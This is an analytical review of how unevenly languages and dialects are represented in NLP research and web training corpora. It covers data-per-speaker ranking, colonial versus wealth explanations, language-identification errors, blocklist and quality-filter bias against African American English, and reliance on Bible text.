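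Dividing the amount of text in each language by its number of speakers changes the ranking. On common estimates of speaker numbers, HPLT 3.0 has roughly 13,000 tokens per speaker of Finnish, 11,000 for English, 4,000 for Basque and 1,200 for Spanish. These figures are rough, partly because the tokeniser cuts long Finnish words into many pieces. Still, a small language in a rich country can have more text per speaker than a world language.

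The least represented languages have hardly any text. *Infini-News* (2026) draws on ten years of news articles from Common Crawl, which include millions a month in each of English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian. Five less common languages chosen for comparison have between ten thousand and a million times fewer articles, and in some months the crawler finds no publisher at all in a given language. Long lists of languages can hide this scarcity. Wilson's team found tags for 7,934 languages on Hugging Face, but 96% of them appear only in datasets that combine several languages. Only 306 have any single-language datasets, and 97 of those have just one.

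### Six classes in 2020, and what has changed

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to rank languages by how much data they have. It begins by comparing Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The two main catalogues of labelled datasets had 69 entries for Dutch and two for Somali.

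Using the same two counts, Wikipedia articles and catalogued datasets, Joshi's team sorted 2,485 languages into six classes.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Cherokee, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Indonesian, Cebuano | 28 | 1.1 billion |
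| 4, "Underdogs" | Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | English, French | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes are crude, partly because each dataset counts as one, however large it is. Zulu and Irish share a class, although about 12 million South Africans speak Zulu at home, more than a hundred times the number of people who speak Irish daily outside education. Cebuano, a Philippine language, is probably in class 3 because a Swedish programmer's bot wrote most of its Wikipedia. The ranking also leaves out many languages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), a follow-up that sorts languages by population and by how endangered they are, counts 6,420.

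Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured how well the technology worked instead of how much data there was. They divided a system's score in each language by the best possible score, which gives a utility *u* between 0 and 1. Then they weighted each language by demand, using its number of speakers *n* and an exponent τ (tau):

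demand = n^τ / Σ n^τ

global utility = Σ (demand × u)

The exponent τ sets the weighting, from counting every language equally at τ = 0 to counting every speaker equally at τ = 1. Suppose a translation system scores 0.9 in a language with 90 million speakers and 0.3 in one with 10 million. Its global utility is 0.60 if languages count equally and 0.84 if speakers do, so a company and a linguist can reasonably disagree about how good the system is. When Blasi's team used a weighting between these two, languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yorùbá ranked near the top of the list for further work.

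In their snapshot, the standard tests of question answering existed in only 17 languages. Speech synthesis was available in more than 630, but in most of them the speech was about half as good as the best English system's. Researchers also had little professional reason to add languages, because papers that covered more of them did not receive more citations.

Joshi's team hoped that models trained on many languages at once would transfer skills from languages with labelled data to those without it, and today's large models do this routinely. The number of labelled datasets is therefore a weaker guide to a language's prospects than it was in 2020. More languages also now have at least some tools. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, reports that at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages have some form of speech recognition. But fewer than 80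 appear in any benchmark, and regional language models serve only 20.

Language models still perform unevenly across languages. GPT-4o averaged 59% on AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 of Africa's better-supported languages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models probably do better, but developers cannot check this for the roughly 2,000 African languages that no benchmark covers.

Even within the European Union, models do not serve all official languages equally well. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares performance with a language's "economic footprint", the sum of the GDPs of the countries where it is official, each multiplied by the share of people there who speak it. For all seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download), performance rose with the footprint, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.78, though only the two highest were statistically significant. Performance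 also tended to be better in languages with more crawled text. The study also concluded, from the number of tokens each model needs per word, that no provider designs its vocabulary with all 24 official EU languages in mind.

### What "low-resource" means

Researchers usually call a language with little digital data or few tools a low-resource language, but they disagree on what it must lack. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 that used the term or its near-synonym "under-resourced". Some used it for languages that lacked funding or had no place in schools and government. Others used it for languages with few speakers, linguists or computers, or for those without enough data, dictionaries or software. Some pointed to communities that have no say in what others build for them. Among the 20 languages that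 came up most often, the most common data problem was a lack of labelled data. One paper set the threshold at about 10,000 Bible verses.

The vagueness matters because languages with the same label can have opposite needs. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, Greenland's main and official language, are both in Joshi's class 1. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers. Only about 2,000 of some 300,000 Cherokee people speak Cherokee, yet it has better digital support. More software is unlikely to save Cherokee if children do not learn the language, but software could be very useful to Greenlanders who already write to their government in Kalaallisut.

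Persian accounts for up to 0.9% of the measured web. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* calls it "annotation-scarce", arguing that it is short of labelled data rather than simply short of digital text. Bengali has gaps in particular tasks. Researchers have worked on Bengali translation and on detecting opinions in Bengali text, but *Structural Silence* (2026) finds that the language remains badly served in programming and education.

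Smart and colleagues note that critics also find the word "resource" Eurocentric, because it treats language as raw material for someone else to mine and refine. On this view, Warlpiri has everything its speakers need to talk to each other, and looks deficient only to a developer who wants data. The criticism fairly describes how the term works, but it is a less persuasive reason to stop measuring the gap, since a Yorùbá speaker who wants to dictate a message may well mind that the software fails.

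### Diversity and equality

Claims that the field has become more diverse often rest on Shannon entropy. If *p* is each language's share of the papers or the text, entropy is:

H = −Σ p ln p

The Shannon index, H, is zero when everything is in one language, and it rises as the shares spread out. For *S* languages, it reaches its maximum, ln S, when all the shares are equal. Dividing by that maximum gives equitability, H / ln S, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not grow merely because there are more languages.

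Economists measure inequality of income with the Gini coefficient, which also works for languages. Take every ordered pair of languages, add up the differences between their shares, and divide by twice the number of languages:

G = ΣΣ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2S

Zero means that all languages have the same share, and values near 1 mean that one language has nearly everything.

Suppose English has 97% of the papers and three other languages have 1% each. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.168. Some years later, English has 95.5% and nine other languages have 0.5% each.

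| Shares | Entropy | Equitability | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.72 |
| 95.5 and nine of 0.5 | 0.282 | 0.123 | 0.855 |

Entropy has risen by two-thirds, so diversity has increased, but equitability has hardly changed. The Gini coefficient has also risen, though this is a little misleading because its maximum is 0.75 with four languages and 0.9 with ten. In both years, the coefficient is about 95% of its maximum. The distribution now covers more languages but is about as uneven as before.

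Held and colleagues found this pattern in about 58,000 papers, nearly everything in the field's main archive up to September 2022. To identify the languages each paper studied, they searched the text for language names, then used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to discard accidental matches, such as an author named Serrano, which is also the name of a Native American language. They kept only languages that both the search and the model had found. The method probably undercounts English, because many papers about English never name the language.

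Entropy has risen over the decades, as Joshi's team had also found. But equitability has not increased significantly since the first proceedings of the field's main conference, and the Gini coefficient has always been in the range that the International Labour Organization calls "extreme inequality". That label is too strong here because the organisation designed its bands for incomes, and equal incomes are at least imaginable, while nobody expects Warlpiri to have as many papers as Mandarin. Neither measure accounts for the number of people who speak each language, and the Gini coefficient would still be very high if every language had papers in proportion to its speakers.

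### Where the researchers work

Held's team worked out where each paper's authors were employed by applying five rules in sequence and stopping at the first that gave an answer. They looked first for an email address ending in a national code such as ".cn", then for the name of a country, then for a postal code that matched a city on the page, then for a known university's email domain, and finally for an institution's name that differed from a known one by at most one character.

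Held and colleagues then compared where annotation and modelling papers come from. For annotation, they used 2,447 papers from LREC, the main conference for language resources, and for modelling, 4,940 papers whose abstracts contained phrases such as "our model" or "our method". Europe produced 60.3% of the annotation papers. South America's share fell from about 2.1% of annotation papers to 0.33% of modelling papers, and Africa's fell from about 0.5% to 0.28%. Together, the two continents have 16.4% of internet users. Held and colleagues conclude that inequality "along colonial boundaries" grows as the technology builds on itself.

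The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. LREC nearly always meets in Europe, so the 60.3% partly reflects who can easily get there. Comparing LREC with papers from many other conferences also confuses differences between stages with differences between venues. The African figures are very small too. If the shares refer to whole papers, Africa had about 13 annotation papers and 14 modelling papers, and its share fell because the modelling sample is twice as large. South America's fall, from about 52 papers to 16, is stronger evidence for the conclusion.

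The largest change is in China's share, which rises from about 3.5% of annotation papers to 29.4% of modelling papers. This change does not follow a colonial boundary. China suffered heavily from European and Japanese imperialism, but it now has a large state, many engineers and a great deal of money for computing.

Other weaknesses affect the whole survey. It counts a Nigerian researcher at an American university as American. Held's team give 2019 as the starting date of these samples in one place and 2015 in another. The archive leaves out most national conferences, and Blasi's team mention that a single Japanese one published 396 papers in 2020. The survey is much better at measuring where people publish than why they publish there.

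### Does colonial history explain the gap?

Smart and colleagues argue that languages became and stayed "low-resource" because of colonial violence, marginalisation and resistance. This is plausible because English or French is still the language of courts, schools and formal jobs in many former colonies, even where most people do not use it. People therefore have fewer occasions to write their own languages, which leaves less text to collect. The disadvantage can also outlast its cause. *Structural Silence* describes a cycle in which languages with more text get better models, which attract more users and investment.

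The main rival to the colonial explanation is wealth. Blasi's team found that the approximate GDP of a language's users predicted the number of papers about it much better than the number of users did. Penedo's corpus also fits this explanation. It has more Italian than Portuguese, although Portugal had a much larger empire than Italy, and most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, which is poorer than Italy. The corpus also has more Dutch than Indonesian (75 billion words against 60 billion), although Indonesian has several times as many speakers. That gap fits the wealth explanation but could also reflect colonial history, since the Dutch ruled Indonesia.

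Foreign rule alone does not determine whether a language has enough annotated data. Denmark ruled Iceland into the twentieth century, Britain ruled Malta until 1964, and Franco's dictatorship drove Basque out of Spanish schools and public life. Oepen's team could still test grammatical analysis in Icelandic, Maltese and Basque because each had enough annotated sentences. Northern Kurdish, which has perhaps 15 million speakers, had too few annotated sentences, or none. Iceland has only about 400,000 inhabitants, but its government pays for language technology, and the Basque government supports schools and broadcasting in Basque. Kurdish has no state of its own, and Turkey, where many of its speakers live, restricted publishing in it until 1991. Luxembourgish had the same shortage despite Luxembourg's wealth, probably because people there do much of their writing in French and German.

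Among the larger languages, Amharic also does not fit a purely colonial account. Ethiopia, where it is mainly spoken, escaped lasting European rule and has long used it in government, but Amharic is in Joshi's class 2, together with Swahili. In a 2019 test that Joshi's team cite, a system that matched English sentences to their translations had an error rate of 61% for Amharic, 46% for Swahili and 8% for Arabic. Somali had no official spelling until 1972. Britain and Italy colonised Somalia, its government collapsed in 1991, and it is among the poorest countries in the world. Because Somali has all these disadvantages at once, comparing it with Dutch cannot show which mattered most.

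Indonesia and the Philippines are both populous archipelagos with hundreds of languages, high literacy, broadly similar incomes and a colonial past. But *M-GATE* reports that Indonesian's share of Common Crawl is more than a hundred times Tagalog's (1.10% compared with 0.010%). The Dutch taught their language to few Indonesians, and the independence movement chose a form of Malay as the national language. In the Philippines, the United States built a mass school system that taught in English, and English still dominates the Philippine internet. Tagalog's share is about the same as Khmer's, although Cambodia is poorer and has less than a fifth of the Philippines' population.

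This suggests that colonial language policy can have an effect beyond those of income, population and literacy, and that having been a colony matters less than which language the schools and the government went on to use. The comparison has weaknesses, though. Filipinos often mix Tagalog and English, and the crawl probably counts many mixed-language pages as English. OBDILCI puts Tagalog at 0.76% and Indonesian at 2.02%, a ratio of less than three to one. Governments also made their own choices after independence, as Táíwò would point out.

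No study appears to have separated the effect of colonial history from the effects of income, population, literacy and state support. Blasi's team say that a full account of the causes is outside their work, and Held's team did not test any rival explanation. Separating these effects is difficult even with good data, because colonial rule helped to determine the other factors. Comparing only countries with equal incomes and the same official language excludes much of any effect that colonial rule had through income and language, but comparing countries without this adjustment may lead researchers to blame colonial rule for poverty that has other origins.

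Studying Hausa might avoid part of this difficulty. Smart and colleagues mention that a colonial border divided its speakers between British Nigeria and French Niger. Britain used Hausa in administration, while France relied much more on French. Comparing how much people write online in Hausa in towns on either side of the border would keep the language the same while the colonial policy differed, although income, schooling and internet access would still need checking.

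## What automatic filters and language labels remove

Most of the text a crawler collects is never used to train a model. When Google researchers made C4, an English corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, they kept only 156 billion of the snapshot's 1.4 trillion English tokens (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). Much of the discarded text was menus, spam and computer code, but one filter also unintentionally removed text that looked like Black Americans' English several times as often as other English.

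### Labels for rare languages

A language identifier learns from text that people have already labelled by language. For many small languages, the only labelled text is religious, mostly the Bible, but the identifier must also recognise very different text, such as posts on football forums. GlotLID, the identifier that Penedo's team used, has an average F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text in *CommonLID*, although the two tests cover different languages. F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of each language's text that the identifier finds.

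Language identification errors do more damage when a language is rare. In *CommonLID*'s combined tests, GlotLID wrongly applied each language's label to an average of 0.006% of texts in other languages. Suppose a crawl of a billion pages includes 10,000 in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, and the identifier finds 9,000 of them. If it also labels 0.006% of the other pages as Ewe, it adds about 60,000 wrong pages, and only 13% of the "Ewe" corpus is in Ewe.

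*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit of 205 corpora from five public collections. Fifty-one volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages, checked around 100 lines from each corpus and marked whether each line was correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In collections of paired translations, they also marked pairs that did not match. Fifteen corpora had no correct lines, and in 87, fewer than half the lines were usable. In mC4, Google's multilingual version of C4, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

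Averages can hide poor data in smaller languages. In mC4, 93% of the text was correct when every sentence counted equally, but only 72% when every language did, because eight large languages make up over 63% of the collection. Kreutzer's team warn of "representation washing", in which a long list of languages gives a false impression of progress. Their sample leaned towards the smallest corpora, and the volunteers did not always speak the language they were judging. But the team asked them to be lenient about translations, so the lines they checked may be worse than the figures suggest.

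Stricter filtering makes corpora cleaner but can leave too little text to use. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language identifier over the worst corpora in one collection, the median share of text in the right languages rose from 14% to 44%, but the identifier removed more than three-quarters of the good text. For Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, the share rose from 8% to 80%, but only about 3,000 of 22,000 sentences were left, probably too few to build anything with.

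Those collections are several years old, but newer tools still mislabel text. None of the eight identifiers in *CommonLID* scored above 75 on every test. GPT-5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2025, nearly matched GlotLID on 76 well-covered languages (92 against 94) but scored far lower on African ones (67 against 91). *CommonLID* also had to use existing identifiers to find pages for people to label, and some volunteers had few pages in their own language. Oepen and colleagues still list language identification as a limitation of their 2025 corpus, especially for closely related languages.

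### Machine-translated pages and small Wikipedias

A page can have the right language label even though no speaker of the language wrote it. Google's patent search, the website that supplies the most text to C4, uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of C4's patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because many offices also accept applicants' own translations.

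Thompson and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, looked for machine translation across the web in 2024. They collected 6.4 billion sentences that had a translation somewhere online and found that 57% of them existed in three or more languages. These translations were generally worse than those in only two languages, which suggests that machines produced many of them. The 57% is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web, but the team concluded that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in some smaller languages.

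Small Wikipedia editions are a particular concern because developers usually treat Wikipedia as clean text. Penedo and colleagues inspected their corpora in more than 500 languages and found that many consisted almost entirely of Bible or Wikipedia pages. In the Kalaallisut edition of Wikipedia, for example, people who did not speak the language wrote most of the text, often using machine translation. In 2025 the edition's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

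A translation model trained on such pages will repeat their mistakes, and editors who use the model can then add more mistakes to Wikipedia. The mistakes can also affect which other texts stay in a corpus, because some of the filters that Penedo's team used have Wikipedia as their standard.

### The C4 blocklist

The simplest filter, a blocklist, compares every word on a page with a list of banned words. In the C4 dataset, a single match removes the whole page. C4's list came from a search engine, which used it to avoid suggesting obscene words as people typed. Some developers block whole websites before checking any text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the web address.

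Dodge's team compared the corpus with a version built without the C4 list to see what the list had removed. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science or law. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the team read 50 of them, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless, so the developers probably wanted most of these removals.

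A model trained on 60 million tweets estimated each page's variety of English, based on how word use varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods the tweets came from. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned.

To see what such a difference does to a variety's share, let *s* be its share before filtering, *a* the proportion of it that the filter removes, and *b* the proportion of everything else that the filter removes:

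new share = s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Suppose a language variety makes up 2% of a crawl, and a filter drops 40% of it and 6% of everything else. The variety's share falls to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.9212), or about 1.3%. A second filter that removed the same proportions would reduce it to about 0.8%. Most pipelines apply several filters in a row, so moderate differences can add up even if no single filter removes most of a variety.

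In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same list and three other filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The students agreed with each other only moderately. The error rate for ordinary web text may be lower, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

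The team also examined sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Among these, the list flagged 77% of sentences about transgender people, 49% of those about cisgender people (people who are not transgender) and 99% of those about Central Americans. Because the figures exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they do not show that the list removes nearly everything written about Central Americans.

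### Text that resembles Wikipedia

A quality classifier gives each page a score instead of looking for banned words. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to tell "good" text from a random sample of Common Crawl. The good text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The classifier was a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ))

Each *x* represents a word or short phrase on the page, each *w* is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and *b* is a constant. Words that are more common in the good examples get positive weights. The choice of examples serves as the definition of good writing, so nobody has to write one.

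In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The articles all belong to one genre, and the researchers matched each school's postcode with census data. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

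Each of these effects is small, but they add up. The team estimates that a school in a fully urban county would score about 11 points above an otherwise similar rural school if house prices in its area were four times as high and the share of graduates was 34 percentage points higher. Still, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

The filter also measures other kinds of quality poorly. It gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores. For essays from an English test for foreign students, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower, which counts against personal writing such as blogs.

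Developers have used many other filters since GPT-3's in 2020. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves. One set of rules, first used for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors', probably because the designers' pages relied on pictures. Regions differed much less, from 26% of pages removed for Northern Europe to 31% for East Asia. The team also found that English-detection tools can drop English pages from countries where most people speak another language, partly because these pages mix languages. The confidence score a page needed to count as English ranged from 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA to 0.99 for C4.

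Developers are now applying English standards to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes filters that extend English classifiers to other languages. For languages with too few benchmarks, the developers checked whether the classifier ranked synthetic, encyclopedia-like text above ordinary web pages. This is a sensible way to catch spam, but a filter could pass and still give low scores to good blogs, jokes and conversations.

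### African American English

Many, but not all, Black Americans speak African American English, which has its own grammar. For example, *he be driving* means that he drives regularly, not that he is driving now. Because of slavery, there are few older texts in African American English, and schools and publishers later kept it out, so most of the text available to researchers comes from social media.

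The people who label African American English often do not speak it. Held and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 6% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were Black, compared with about 13% of the American population. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* and warn that annotators who do not know the variety may mislabel its grammar or mark harmless speech as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns the same mistakes, and developers may then use it to filter the next corpus. Researchers have tried telling annotators a writer's likely race before they judge a post, but Held and colleagues doubt that any current fix is enough, partly because the variety differs by region and generation.

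The most detailed audit, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American English. Its highest share was 0.18% of documents, in a corpus with little filtering. Its share was 0.007% in RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The paper also compared 16 filters on equal samples of African American English and the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English. Two of the other three were trained on Wikipedia, so using Wikipedia as the standard does not always put African American English at a disadvantage.

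Deas's team also found a serious weakness in the method that they and Dodge's team both used to find African American English. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts the model picked out of C4. They found features of the variety in only 45% of the texts the model was moderately sure about and 23% of those it was surest about. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. Some of the 42% that Dodge's team counted as lost African American English was therefore probably spam.

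Much of the real material is also unlike ordinary speech. About 12% of the documents the model picked out of C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Of the texts that did contain features of the variety, the readers judged 51% unlikely to be by native speakers. They judged most of these to be machine-made, and others came from companies imitating Black speech in their marketing. A model trained on this material may learn a caricature, and including more of it would not necessarily help.

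The variety would be scarce in C4 even without the blocklist, which by Deas and colleagues' count reduced its share from 0.11% to just under 0.08%. Most of the filters treated transcripts of real conversations better than lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. Better data would probably have to come from Black speakers who agree to provide it, since collecting more without their consent could expose private information.

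### Whether "colonial" fits a variety of English

Held's team use the idea of internal colonialism to explain why this can be called colonial, even though African American English is a form of the colonisers' own language and its speakers are citizens of the world's richest country. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue that design choices such as dialect labels and error thresholds can work like a language policy even if nobody writes one down. They compare the status of African American English in the United States with that of Afro-Brazilian Portuguese in Brazil. In both countries, descendants of enslaved Africans speak a variety of a European language that institutions treat as inferior.

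Slavery explains the shortage of older texts better than it explains the filters. The GPT-3 filter also gives lower scores to writing from rural schools, regardless of their pupils' race, and to poetry and plays that have won Pulitzer Prizes. A preference for formal, edited writing explains these scores without reference to colonial rule, but it does not explain why so many annotators and classifiers wrongly label Black speech as abusive.

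Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its words from English, grew out of trade with Europeans on the West African coast and spread under British rule, while schools taught standard English. *CommonLID* removed stray English lines from its data but had to exempt Pidgin because its software too often mistook Pidgin for English.

American power also affects which of these varieties researchers notice. Held and colleagues point out that African American English has received more attention than Jamaican Patois or Haitian Creole because so much of the research comes from the United States. Speakers of African American English are disadvantaged in their own country but more visible to researchers than Black speakers elsewhere in the Americas.

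### The case for filtering, and the cost of fairer filters

Few developers would train on an unfiltered crawl. In one of the collections Kreutzer's team checked, pornography made up more than 10% of the sampled text in 11 languages. Bad text also makes models worse. Across 21 languages, the team found that the estimated number of good sentences predicted a translation model's quality better than the total number of sentences (rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.66). Penedo and colleagues found that their filtered corpus produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Even the C4 blocklist had some of its intended effect, since the pages it left contained fewer offensive and stereotyped examples of African American English.

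It is still unclear whether fairer filters would make models worse, because none of these audits involved training a model on text selected by a fairer filter. Indirect evidence suggests that any loss in performance need not be large. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing toxic text made models less likely to produce it but lowered their benchmark scores. Gururangan and colleagues cite an experiment in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter also made models worse. Current filters are therefore not always the best choice even for performance, and Penedo's results suggest that adjusting them to each language can help.

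The pages of apparent African American English that the blocklist removed from C4 amount to about 0.05% of the corpus, so restoring them could hardly change a language model's average performance. But developers would have to find them with a model that is wrong more than half the time. Dropping the blocklist altogether would restore 30 million pages, including pornography.

A direct test would be to train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, changing only the filter, and compare how well they understand African American English, how often they produce abuse, and how they score on the usual benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain almost no African American English, so on their own they could make a fairer filter look useless. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a successful model would not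 necessarily reply in African American English.

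## Whose knowledge the data contains

A corpus can be entirely in Yorùbá and contain little beyond what is in English Wikipedia or the Bible. If a developer translated a million English Wikipedia articles into flawless Yorùbá, a model trained on them could explain the Super Bowl in Yorùbá, but it would have learned nothing new about the markets, family histories and local quarrels that people in Ibadan write about. Conversely, a model can learn a good deal of Yorùbá history without any Yorùbá text, because Samuel Johnson, a Yorùbá clergyman, wrote *The History of the Yorubas* in English.

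### When a gap is an injustice

Critics often describe missing knowledge as an epistemic injustice. Fricker (2007), in *Epistemic Injustice*, defined this as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower", and distinguished two kinds. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice makes a listener believe a speaker less than she deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts Fricker's example from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which a woman has good evidence about her fiancé's disappearance but his father dismisses it as female intuition. Hermeneutical injustice happens when a society lacks the concepts some members need to make sense of their experience. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it struggled to explain what was wrong, even to themselves.

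*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies both ideas to language models. It finds testimonial injustice where models mistranslate or rank down what people write in less powerful languages, and hermeneutical injustice where the training data lack the words for a community's concepts. Testimonial injustice fits poorly, because Fricker's listener is prejudiced against the speaker, while a model that mistranslates Yorùbá may have had too little of it to learn from. Hermeneutical injustice fits better, because Fricker considers it purely structural, so nobody has to be at fault. But Yorùbá speakers themselves have the concepts that are missing from the data. Since Fricker, the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Trystan Goetze have argued that a marginalised group can understand its own experience well and still suffer hermeneutical injustice, because more powerful people do not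 share its concepts. This version describes language data much better than Fricker's original.

Software can also lose a concept in translation. Hungarian has everyday words for an elder brother and a younger brother, but its word for a brother of any age is rare. In 2022 Khishigsuren and colleagues reported that machine translation turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into Hungarian that meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me". *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) defines language modelling bias as "uneven per-language performance under similar test conditions". This definition makes the bias measurable, but the result depends on the test. A test written in English and then translated will rarely check for a distinction that English lacks, so a system could score equally well in English and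 Hungarian and still make the mistake about brothers.

People can also lose access to knowledge that already exists. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) warns that speakers of under-represented languages receive different information from models because developers gave their languages low priority. A farmer who asks in Yorùbá about a crop disease and gets a worse answer than he would in English has reason to complain, even if no Yorùbá knowledge is missing from the data.

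Many gaps in language data are not unjust. A model may lack information about a card game played in one village in Luxembourg, for example, without any injustice to the players. In Fricker's account, a gap is unjust only if it comes from a prejudice built into a society's shared concepts and hides a significant part of people's experience. Critics of a corpus therefore need to show how the gap arose as well as that it exists.

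### The Bible as training data

The Bible is unusually convenient for developers because translators have carefully put it into more than 2,000 languages, it is often free, and its numbered verses let software pair each sentence with its translation. For *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) searched the field's main archive for "bible" and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results, because the search engine's count varies. Of 88 relevant papers he checked by hand, 48% concerned at least one Indigenous language. Papers in the archive mostly describe the Bible as large, available and multilingual, and seldom mention that it is a religious text.

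In 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in Penedo and colleagues' corpus (70%), more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Many of these combinations have fewer than 20 documents, so the figure describes the many languages with little text rather than most of the text in the corpus. There may also be more ordinary writing online in these languages than the corpus suggests, because Penedo and colleagues used a language identifier that was often trained on scripture alone for a given language.

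A translation can introduce its own account of local knowledge, as the Yorùbá Bible did. Samuel Crowther, who led the translation, used the name Èṣù for the devil. In Yorùbá religion, Èṣù is a trickster and a messenger between people and the gods. A model that learned Yorùbá mainly from this Bible would use the name as many Christians do, which is wrong by the standards of the older religion. Crowther was Yorùbá himself, and many Yorùbá Christians now use the name as he did, so the choice is hard to dismiss as an outsider's mistake. But many Yorùbá speakers are Muslims, and religious data represents them less well. Hutchinson reports that an audit of an early version of Google's MADLAD-400 found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages and text from Jehovah's Witnesses in 37, but reported no significant amounts of the Quran in any.

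Speech models rely on scripture too. Religious recordings make up a substantial part of the training data for models that cover 1,300 and more than 4,000 languages, according to *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026). The paper's own tests use Bible recordings with only one speaker for each of 48 languages, so a single voice represents all speakers of a language.

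Meta used recorded readings of the New Testament for a speech project covering more than 1,000 languages. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) reports that the team consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for machine learning. Pine wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026) with the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project. In it, Pine objects that Meta built synthetic voices in four Indigenous languages of Canada without the knowledge or permission of the people recorded. The ethicists could judge whether Christians would object to this use of the text, but not whether the people who read it aloud would agree to the use of their voices.

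Churches can also withdraw the material. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, trained translation systems on JW300, a collection of about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Hutchinson reports that in 2023 the network received legal advice that this use breached copyright, and that the Jehovah's Witnesses refused its request for permission. African researchers lost a major source of text in African languages because a religious organisation based in the United States owned the translations.

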